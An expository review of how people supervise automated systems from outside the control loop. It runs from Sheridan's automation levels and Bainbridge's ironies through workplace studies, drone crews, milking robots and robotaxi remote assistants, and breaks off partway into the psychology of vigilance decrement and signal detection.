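# Human Agency and Engagement When People Supervise Autonomous Systems from Outside

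## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system from outside?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when necessary, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. Chemical plant operators work this way, as do airline pilots with the autopilot on and, more recently, programmers who hand a long job to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have worried for about half a century about how this arrangement affects the supervisor. Supervisors may stop paying attention, lose track of events, be unable to step in when it matters, or stop feeling that the result is their doing.

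In an invented example, a grower raises tomatoes in a two-hectare greenhouse. For twenty years she walked the rows, cranked the roof vents by hand and picked with a crew. Now a climate computer reads the sensors and moves the vents and heating valves, robots pick the fruit, and she works from an office in the next town. On Monday she sets the week's targets, 21 °C by day and 17 °C by night, and enters the rows for the robots to pick. She spends most of the week looking at graphs. On Thursday a robot stalls against a fallen stem, so she stops it and sends someone to clear the row. On Friday she compares the harvest with her plan and lowers next week's night temperature by a degree.

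Her week follows a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, describes this cycle for all supervisors. The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Supervisors make small adjustments all the time while monitoring, give new instructions somewhat later after an intervention, and use what they learn to change their plans only at long intervals. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

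### Outside the loop and outside the place

A control loop is the chain of measuring something, comparing it with a target, acting on it and measuring again. The greenhouse has two, one inside the other, as Sheridan (1984) describes in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. The computer closes the inner loop through the process itself, and the human closes the outer loop through the computer. The grower is outside the inner loop. She changes a number in the computer, which operates the vents, instead of opening a vent herself when the air feels close.

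Under Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, a system counts as supervisory control only if the computer acts on new information with no more than a blanket authorisation. Their broader definition also includes a computer that condenses data into displays, or expands a command into detailed movements, without any feedback of its own. The two can look identical to the supervisor, since she sees and acts only through the computer. Suppose a grower orders a vent to open by 30 per cent and the wind pushes it shut. Whether anything corrects it depends on which kind of system she has, and her screen may not show which kind it is.

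The other sense of "outside" is distance. It often accompanies the first sense, but Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, points out that supervisory control does not require the machine to be remote. If the grower steers a picking robot by joystick, watching through its camera, she is away from the plants but inside the loop. If she stands among the plants while the climate computer works the vents, she is present but outside the loop. Distance deprives her of information, such as the smell of mould or the sound of a straining motor, while being outside the loop means she no longer acts herself. Process operators who moved into control rooms experienced some of both.

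Engineers had a practical reason to combine the two. In the 1960s they found that signal delays made remote arms and vehicles hard to steer directly. Sheridan recounts how supervisory control offered a way around this problem by having the person send only goals while a computer at the far end reacts immediately. A similar delay can occur without any distance when one supervisor divides her time among many machines.

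Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" differently from both of these senses, to describe a supervisor who no longer acts on a process or follows it closely enough to take over well. The grower is outside the inner loop by design, but whether she is also out of the loop in this other sense depends on her own involvement in the process.

### How much the machine does

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does the whole job. Over the next three levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 7 it acts first and always reports afterwards.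 At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only when its program calls for a report. At level 10 it acts without reference to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal when the supervisor is inattentive, because the system now treats her silence as consent instead of refusal. If the grower is asleep, an irrigation system at level 5 leaves the plants dry, while one at level 6 carries out whatever watering the software selected.

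According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the all-or-nothing way people then talked about automation. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, though its authors never meant it to. A bigger limitation is that it gives a whole task one number, even though a machine may do nearly all of one part and none of another.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. They offered the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The grower's handling of grey mould, a fungus that thrives in damp air, illustrates two points on the model.

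| Stage | Advisory setting | Autonomous setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors record humidity and leaf wetness | The same |
| Analysing it | Software estimates the risk of mould | The same |
| Choosing an action | The grower decides whether and how to dry the air | Software selects a mix of heat and ventilation |
| Carrying it out | The grower sets vents and heating | Motors and valves move, and she gets a report |

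The autonomous setting has the higher degree of automation, which is how much of the task the machine does, based on the stages it covers and its authority at each. Later experiments vary the degree of automation to see how well people take over. It can only be used to rank systems, and some systems can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one greenhouse has a system that diagnoses problems superbly but leaves every decision to the grower, while another has a crude thermostat that opens the vents by itself. The first has more automation in the earlier stages and the second has more in the later ones, so we can't say which has more overall.

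Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to an article by the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models, which are built on stages of human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is safest to use the stages to describe what the machine does, and to find out what the person then does by observation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Nothing so far implies that the grower is worse at her job than before. The classic argument for thinking so comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants. It begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to get rid of them. He automates whatever he can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job. The designer also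 makes mistakes, so human error stays in the system.

Two duties usually remain: to watch the automatic system, and to take over (or call someone who can) when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, argues that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log will not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also lacks a good standard to check the computer against, since the company installed it because it does the job better than she does. If it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, she cannot follow its decisions as they happen. She can only decide whether they look acceptable, which requires the same judgement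 that the company thought inadequate when it installed the computer.

To take over from an automated system, an operator needs several things at once, and automation undermines each of them. One is manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. Bainbridge argues that operators lose their sense of how strongly to act and when if they don't use it, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. Another is knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge by applying it and seeing the results, and the less they use it, the less easily they recall it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have that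 experience.

The operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls this working storage, meaning the predictions and half-made decisions that a person at the controls keeps in mind, as distinct from raw readings. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over suddenly does not have that time. Since the system has probably just failed, the supervisor also needs more skill than usual and a lighter load, but is likely to have neither.

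Bainbridge sums this up as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most reliable systems, which almost never need an operator to intervene, may therefore require the most spending on training.

Some steps in this argument hold almost by definition. Partial automation leaves some tasks to people, and an operator who takes over after a failure does so in abnormal conditions. The other steps are claims about people, and their support in 1983 was uneven. The half-hour limit rests on vigilance experiments, and whether it applies to a grower with four graphs and a telephone needs testing. Bainbridge cites several studies on the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none for the crucial claim that experienced operators become inexperienced ones when they don't use their skills. The warning about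 the next generation is a reported worry. She also cites nothing for the claim that operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Her most vivid evidence on morale is a single anecdote about a plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless the managers were there.

Her paper also cites evidence that complicates the conclusion. In one study, people did better with manual control when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply during emergencies in the aircraft itself, presumably because they were freer to think. Automating part of a person's work can reduce their understanding of the process or give them more opportunity to think about it, and the ironies cover only the first possibility.

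The point about checking also holds only if judging a decision takes the same abilities as making it. Often it does, but the grower can tell that a row has wilted without being able to compute a watering schedule. A slower and less expert supervisor can still be useful when results are easy to judge and come before the damage is done.

Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, published a tribute to Bainbridge's paper in 2017 under the same title, *Ironies of Automation*. He judged that the problems it described were still unresolved and illustrated them with later accidents. He also counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge by November 2016, which is a measure of influence. The accidents show that these failures happen, but not how often supervisors prevent them.

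### Five things a supervisor can lose

The words "disengaged" and "alienation" each cover too much. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated note, lists under "alienation" physical separation from the task, deskilling, loss of worker control, misplaced trust, a sense of not being productive and the abandonment of responsibility. Some of these are facts about the workplace and others are feelings, and finding one does not establish the others. At least five things need separate names: attention, situation awareness, skill, sense of agency and actual control.

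Attention is whether the grower is looking and thinking about what she sees. It can lapse even when everything else is in order. After three uneventful weeks, she leaves the graphs open while she does her accounts, though she is still highly skilled at running the vents by hand. How much she checks depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that this may not match how trustworthy it is.

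Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Sheridan and Hennessy say that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of every event at once. She can also miss an important event while watching the screen closely. Suppose a greenhouse roof vent jams open on a cold night while the grower watches the temperature graph. The computer compensates with more heat, so the line stays flat at 17 °C until the boiler reaches its limit and the temperature drops. Bainbridge describes this problem, in which automatic control hides a failure by correcting for it.

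She may also have felt quite sure of herself, but Sheridan treats being sure and being right as separate quantities. Suppose the grower sorts the state of her greenhouse into sixteen combinations of temperature and humidity. If she has no idea which one holds, her uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If she is certain of one, she has 4 bits of what Sheridan calls knowledge. If she gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each, she has 1.5 bits of uncertainty left and 2.5 bits of knowledge. Neither quantity depends on whether she is right. Sheridan measures that with calibration, which compares her probabilities *p* with reference probabilities *q*, for instance by adding up *q* log(*q*/*p*) over all the states. The sum is zero when the two agree and infinite when she gives zero probability to something that can happen, such as a jammed vent. Under the standard rule for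 updating probabilities, no evidence can then raise that probability above zero.

A supervisor can be aware of what is happening but lack the skill to take over. The grower's young assistant started work after the robots were installed. He sees the heating working too hard, infers that a vent is open and correctly expects frost damage by four in the morning. But he has never run the greenhouse by hand and does not know where to begin. This leaves the grower with the same problem as if the assistant had forgotten how, but the assistant needs to learn the skill for the first time rather than refresh it.

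The last two are the easiest to confuse. Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects. Actual control is whether what the supervisor does, or could do in the time available, changes what happens. Actual control depends partly on the other three, since a working stop button is little use to someone who does not see trouble coming. It can also fail because of the machine alone. For example, a software update might make the climate computer ignore the grower's targets and follow its own plan, which nearly always matches what she would have asked for. When she moves the slider, the temperature follows, so she feels in control of the greenhouse even though she no longer is. If the update is undone, she regains control, because her targets take effect and every robot stops when she presses the button. But she may still feel that the machines grew her prize-winning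 tomatoes.

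## What changed when people left the process for the control room?

Marx wrote the notebooks published as *Grundrisse* (English translation 1973) in 1857 and 1858, long before control rooms existed. They describe a worker who looks after a machine instead of making things. In Marx's account, when a craftsman works with a tool, the result depends on how skilfully he handles it. An automatic machine has the skill built in, and the worker only "supervises it and guards against interruptions".

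Marx regarded this as a loss for the worker. The science that makes the machine run is not in the worker's head, and it acts on him as "an alien power". He has to work at the machine's pace. In Marx's account, inventors sometimes gave machines their skill by applying science directly, but more often employers had already divided a job into simpler and simpler operations, until a mechanism could do them. The employer then owned the worker's way of working in the form of a machine, and the worker's ability to work lost value. Marx thought this was why workers fought against machinery.

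The famous phrase comes a little later, in a more hopeful passage. As industry grows, Marx writes, wealth depends less on hours worked and more on the state of science and technology. The human being relates to production "more as watchman and regulator" and steps to its side instead of being its chief actor. People now master nature by setting an industrial process to work on it, and their collective understanding is the real source of wealth. He expected labour time to stop being the measure of wealth, and production for exchange to break down as a result. Necessary work would shrink to a minimum, and everyone would have time to develop as an artist, a scientist or whatever else they liked.

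For Marx, the difference between the two pictures is who owns the machine. He argues that machinery makes workers dependent only insofar as it is capital and they work for a wage, and that the same machine would be just as useful under another arrangement. Under capitalism, employers reduce the labour that each product needs but still treat labour time as the source of wealth, so workers do not get the saved hours for themselves.

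Employers still pay watchmen by the hour, so the predicted breakdown has not come. Marx also gives no observations of what watching does to a person's attention or ability. Scholars still disagree about the passage's purpose. *Marx against Marx* argues that its main theme is fixed capital (machines and other lasting equipment) and that this focus narrows its treatment of labour. Adler, in *Marx machines and skill*, finds Marx surprisingly optimistic about the long-run trend in skill requirements. In the 1950s, a few researchers went to see whether watching a machine takes more skill than working by hand.

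### Inside the automated plants

Most early writing on automation had little evidence to support it. Morris Horowitz and Irwin Herrenstadt examined more than 500 titles on the subject and found that the great majority were speculation based on general impressions, a few conversations with industrialists or union leaders, or a handful of other people's case studies. Braverman quotes them in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a 1974 book on how employers organise work.

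James Bright of Harvard Business School was an exception. In research begun in 1954 and published in 1958 as *Automation and Management*, Bright analysed thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, an oil refinery, a fertiliser plant and a small coal mine. Bright placed every operation on a scale of seventeen levels of mechanisation, starting with the bare hand, and judged what each level required of the operator, including knowledge, experience and decision-making. As mechanisation increased, the skill required rose for the first four levels and then fell, a pattern Bright called the "hump".

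Bright gives the example of a metalworker, who needs a good deal of dexterity to use a file. When he switches to a power tool that he still guides by hand, he becomes a machinist and needs more skill, because he must also understand and adjust the machine. Once the machine guides the tool, the job is mostly starting it, feeding it, patrolling and inspecting. At levels 9 to 11, the machine signals when it needs attention, and most of the required skills decline further. At the top six levels, it corrects itself, and Bright rates the operator's contribution as little or nothing, with vague exceptions for responsibility and education. Bright allowed that more complicated equipment could require more knowledge, but thought it more often required less.

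Bright discussed these conclusions with 300 to 400 industrialists and presented them to perhaps 3,000 people in all. Hardly anyone objected, except about maintenance work. This is weak evidence, since industrialists do not operate the controls themselves. Bright was writing for managers and advised them to stop demanding more education than a job needed. He also expected trouble over pay. Unterberger, in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, quotes his prediction that a fair assessment would often rate the automated job as worth less than the old one.

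The ratings describe what a self-correcting machine needs from its operator while it is working, but not what it needs when it fails, which was Bainbridge's concern. Bright's hump could therefore be accurate about normal running and still be a poor guide to how much training to pay for.

While Bright asked what automated jobs required, Blauner (1964), in *Alienation and freedom*, asked how workers experienced them. He compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators, using an existing national survey of factory workers along with case studies and interviews. According to *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, a history of this kind of research, he also drew on Marx's early writings and his own time as an industrial labourer. He divided alienation into four parts: powerlessness, or having no control at work; meaninglessness, or not seeing how one's task fits into the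 whole; isolation, or not belonging; and self-estrangement, when work is only a means to an end.

Printers, who still practised a craft, were among the least alienated. Alienation was higher among textile workers, highest on the car assembly line, and lower again in the chemical plants. Chemical operators could move around and set their own pace, and a team looked after a whole section of the process. Much of their day was quiet. By Bright's ratings these were some of the emptiest jobs in industry, but Blauner thought they gave workers back some of the freedom the assembly line had taken away.

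It is hard to be sure that automation made the difference, because chemical and car companies also differ in pay, job security and much else. Jon Shepard partly addressed this by drawing his craftsmen and assembly-line workers from the same industry, car manufacturing, and comparing them with people who monitored equipment in oil refineries. The refinery workers were again less alienated than the assembly-line workers. But they worked in a different industry, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of monitoring equipment from the effect of working for an oil company.

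Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes workplaces in the middle of the change. According to her website, she conducted multi-year studies of offices and factories that had recently moved to computers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* lists three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurer and a telecommunications company among her sites. She was more interested in how it felt to work with the computers than in what they produced.

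The older pulp-mill operators had learned to judge the pulp by its feel and smell, and the equipment by its sound. After computerisation, they sat in a control room and had to work out from numbers what was happening in the mill. An operator who was excellent at the old work could be lost in the new job. Zuboff called the first kind of skill "action-centered" and the second "intellective". A Los Angeles Times review (1988) describes intellective skill as turning raw data on a screen into meaningful information and useful knowledge.

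Zuboff's operators lost one skill and needed another, which they might not get the chance to learn, so their experience was not simply the decline in skill described by Bright's hump. Zuboff coined the word "informating" for the way a computer that automates a process also produces a record of it. Operators can use that record to understand the whole mill better than anyone could by touch, but managers can also use it to watch the operators. She predicted that the pursuit of efficiency would push companies towards sharing the information and involving workers in solving problems, so that the line between managers and manual workers would fade. Her observations are stronger evidence of what the change was like for people who already knew the process by hand than for people hired afterwards.

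### Why Blauner and Braverman disagree

Braverman built on Bright's ratings but drew a much angrier conclusion. His book synthesises history, engineering texts and industry reports on trades from bread to typesetting. In all of them, he argues, management takes control away from the worker and gives it to a device that management controls "from outside the direct process". As evidence of intent, he quotes Thilliez, a Renault engineer who introduced machine tools that follow coded instructions. In 1967 Thilliez wrote that the technique separates intellectual work from execution, and recommended it as the most profitable way to organise a factory.

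This seems to contradict Blauner directly, but Bright and Blauner were comparing the operator with different people. A chemical operator's day is enviable compared with an assembly-line worker's, but he has lost a great deal compared with a craftsman who understood the whole job and decided how to do it. Different kinds of plant can't explain the disagreement, since Bright's sample included a refinery and a chemical works.

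Blauner and Braverman also counted different things as control. In *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of Blauner's book, Hausknecht points out that the book leaves out some forms of alienation because it assumes that manual workers care only about control over their immediate work. An operator might decide when to do his rounds, like the people on his shift and not have to keep pace with a conveyor belt, while engineers in another building choose the recipe and head office considers whether the shift needs four people or three. Blauner would emphasise the operator's freedom during the shift, while Braverman would emphasise the engineers' control over the recipe.

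Blauner and Braverman can both be right about the operator, because whether he feels free at work and whether he has any power over how the plant runs are separate questions, much like the sense of agency and actual control. Blauner's evidence that operators were content shows little about how much they knew. Braverman relies heavily on what managers and engineers wrote, which is better evidence of what they wanted than of what workers could do. A better test would follow the same workers through automation and measure their skill, decision-making power and feelings separately.

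### What distance adds

The operators in these studies could usually still go and look at the process themselves. A pulp-mill worker who distrusted a gauge could walk out to the vat. Operators whose control room is in another city can't do this and have to rely on the screen.

Mariners use the term "ship sense" for the feel of how a vessel is moving, which they get from the tilt of the deck, the vibration of the engine and the view from the bridge. MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed a shore control centre for unmanned cargo ships in which one operator would watch six vessels. Yemao Man, Monica Lundh and Thomas Porathe, who worked on the project's human factors, argued that operators lose this bodily connection to the ship when they move ashore and that displays have to make up for it somehow. An officer on a bridge feels a heavy roll even when not paying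 attention, but an operator on shore has to notice it on a display while also watching five other ships. The work used prototypes and simulators, so it can't be used to estimate how often this problem would cause accidents in a working fleet.

Distance also causes delay. The satellite link to a military drone can take a second or more to carry a command out and a picture back. That is tolerable when the aircraft is circling at altitude but not when it is landing. The US Air Force therefore long used local crews for take-off and landing, while crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission. The crews in the United States are also too far away for anyone to shoot back at them.

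Drone crews work in safety, thousands of miles from their targets, and this worried critics. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that killing by screen and joystick could breed a "Playstation" mentality. But the cameras let crews see their targets in more detail than earlier bomber crews could. A crew may follow one man for days or weeks, learn when he gets up and see him with his children. If they then strike, they often keep watching to examine the result, which the pilot of a fast jet seldom sees.

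Drone pilots were out of physical danger but apparently still under strain. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared 709 US Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone pilots had mental health diagnoses or counselling at a rate of 25.0 per 1,000 person-years, against 15.9 for the others. After adjustment for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, the drone pilots' rate was only 1.1 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). In a survey of 1,084 drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) found that 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, less than the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from deployment.

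This strain may not all be a sign of engagement. Drone crews also work long hours on rotating shifts with too few staff, and in surveys they often blame these conditions for their stress. Pilots of every kind have reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can end a flying career. And a person can be deeply affected by one strike after weeks of boredom. (The next section describes an experiment on this boredom.) Still, the evidence suggests that distance alone doesn't make people stop caring about what they see.

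Dairy farming shows automation without distance, because a farmer with a milking robot still lives next to his cows. The cows walk up to be milked when they like, day or night, and a mechanical arm attaches the cups. Instead of standing behind each cow twice a day, the farmer gets a list showing her yield, how often she came and the electrical conductivity of her milk, which tends to rise when an udder is infected. The robot phones him if something jams, even at three in the morning.

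Lewis Holloway, Christopher Bear and Katy Wilkinson (2014), who studied British farms with and without milking robots, and Clemens Driessen and Leonie Heutinck (2015), who studied Dutch farms, describe a relationship between farmers and cows that changed rather than weakened. Some farmers miss the daily contact. But some felt that they knew their cows in a new way, or better, because they had figures for every animal and could walk among the herd without having to get the milking done. This resembles what Zuboff hoped for in the mills, except that the farmer can check the screen against the cow. However, farmers who have just spent a lot of money on a robot have good reason to praise it, and feeling that they know a cow better does not prove that they will spot a lame one sooner.

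### The people behind driverless cars

Remote staff for driverless cars work under nearly all the conditions described above. They are far away, see through cameras, face no danger, and each serve many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company, the largest American robotaxi operator, had about 70 of them on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person. Each week the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for every hour that one of these people was on duty.

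Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, and Waymo does not ask its staff to. An agent waits in a pool until a car sends a request, answers it, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The next request may come from a different car. The driving software keeps control of the car throughout and can reject the agent's advice. Waymo objects to comparisons with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end.

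The other companies described similar arrangements when Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them in February 2026. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff advise its driverless lorries when the lorries request it, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. Tesla, the main exception, told Markey that its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. The table combines the replies with figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) obtained through follow-up questions and reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

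| Company | When remote staff step in | Direct control of the vehicle | Reported signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | When a lorry requests help | None | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | To suggest a driving choice or approve the car's proposal | None | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | When a car requests help | None | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | When a car meets an unusual situation | None | 200 milliseconds |
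| Tesla | When a car or passenger requests help | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | When a car requests help | A 2 mph move off a fast road, unused outside training | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | When a car requests help, though staff also monitor the fleet | None | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The delays matter less than they would for someone at a steering wheel, because a car that has stopped to wait for an answer does not move during the delay. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that the Markey report cites as potentially dangerous for remote driving. The report concedes that no research or federal standard establishes how much delay is too much for giving advice. It criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, about half of the total, who need a local driving licence but not an American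 one. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex work for a team in the United States.

Most of these people are not supervisors in the full sense of the previous section, because they do not set the car's goals or follow what it is doing. Zoox's staff are harder to classify, because its letter describes them as monitoring the robotaxis but not being "in the loop" until a request arrives. The company also reduces the number of available robotaxis if its staff are too busy, which puts some limit on their workload.

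Agents who answer requests don't have to spend hours watching cars that are driving well, but an agent from a pool starts with no knowledge of the situation and has seconds to catch up. Someone who had been watching might have some idea of how it developed, and Bainbridge's plant operators got a head start by coming in early. Remote staff can also see and hear less than anyone in the car. Motional's staff see through the exterior cameras and sensors and cannot hear sound from the cabin. Zoox's staff can hear what the car's own microphones pick up.

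The companies describe much the same job, but their working conditions vary a good deal. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, and leave their desks for breaks. May Mobility's staff work under eight hours, with ten minutes off for every 75 worked. Tesla's spend about seven and a half hours actively at the desk. Waymo lets agents log out when they are tired, and the system reassigns their tasks. None of the companies' replies includes results showing that one schedule keeps people more alert than another.

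All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This is the most important missing number because it would show whether remote staff are a backup, needed perhaps once a month per car, or a routine part of the driving, needed on every trip. Waymo reports that the rate per mile has fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, but it treats the rate itself and the ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

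The companies insist that advice is not driving. In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it met the industry's own definition of remote assistance. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the distinction and maintains that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He cares whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The companies have the stronger case on who steers, except where Tesla lets remote staff steer as a last resort, but a remote assistant can change what a car does without steering it.

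On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board has not yet determined the cause.

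Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither looks likely to be the main explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the bus stood still with its signals on throughout. Five drivers who were there in person passed the same bus. The incident also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous advice. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the software can detect the cyclist and wait. Here the software asked for a fact it could not determine from its own sensors, so it had little to check the answer against.

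## Why does a supervisor's attention drift?

Waymo's remote staff receive a request when a car needs help, but most supervisors have to notice trouble themselves, and people usually get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that gave away German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the job called the clock test. Observers watched a pointer move round a plain white background in regular steps and had to report the occasional double jump (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and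 its decrement*). Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

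Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't apply to every monitoring task, though. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and his associates in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch, their performance declined from the first signal. A grower watching four graphs might therefore do a mediocre job all day, rather than start well and get worse after half an hour.

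### Used up, or spent on something else?

One explanation is that telling a signal from a near-signal takes effort, which depletes a limited supply of attention that only rest restores. A rival explanation is that watching is too easy, and so little happens that the observer gets bored and her mind wanders. According to some newer theories, the supply of attention stays constant, but people gradually devote less of it to the task because other thoughts come to seem more worthwhile.

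Keeping supervisors busier may not be enough to stop their attention from drifting, which suggests that boredom is not the only cause. In *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024) showed everyone the same kinds of pictures but varied how many kinds they had to respond to. Detection of the rare target declined over time whether people had one task, two or three, and it declined most with three. An earlier experiment had suggested that having two tasks prevented the decline, but this one did not replicate that result. The comparison is limited because the three-task results came from earlier studies and half of the participants were receiving mild electrical brain stimulation.

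In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, 30 people doing a simple reaction-time task said they were thinking of something else about two-thirds of the times they were asked. Most of this mind-wandering was unintentional. It increased after the first block of trials and then levelled off.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, used feedback to test two explanations for drifting attention. Students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key for every 0, but not for a D or a backward D. After each block of 90 characters, about half of the students saw their accuracy as a percentage, while the rest saw only that the block had ended. Everyone got the same ten-second pause. If effort drains a limited supply, seeing the percentage might make people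 try harder, but their performance should still fall at the same rate. If people are shifting their attention to other thoughts, the percentage could prompt them to shift it back and so reduce the decline.

In a nine-minute version of Robison and colleagues' task with 595 students, the ability to tell targets from non-targets fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly at all with it. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, it fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback made no difference in a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university. These students had higher scores on reasoning tests, and when the researchers reanalyzed their data, they found that feedback had mostly helped people with lower scores. That may explain the third result, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

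The first two experiments count against depletion as a complete explanation, because a percentage on a screen cannot restore depleted mental resources. The load experiment counts against boredom as a complete explanation. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain everything and that several causes often operate at once.

### Failing to see and failing to report

An observer's detection rate can fall even if she sees as well as before. Suppose the grower checks photographs of leaves for grey mould. At nine o'clock she flags 84 per cent of the mouldy leaves and 16 per cent of the healthy ones. By eleven she flags only 50 per cent of the mouldy leaves, but just 2 per cent of the healthy ones. She may still be as good at telling them apart, but want more evidence before she says "mould".

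Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the proportion of signals she reports, *F* the proportion of non-signals she reports, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Her sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and her criterion, or reluctance to report, is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. At nine o'clock, *z*(*H*) is about 1 and *z*(*F*) about −1, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. At eleven, *z*(*H*) is 0 and *z*(*F*) about −2, so *d′* is still 2 but *c* has risen to 1. If she had been losing the ability to see mould, she might instead have flagged 69 per cent of the mouldy leaves and 31 per cent of the healthy ones, giving a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of 0.

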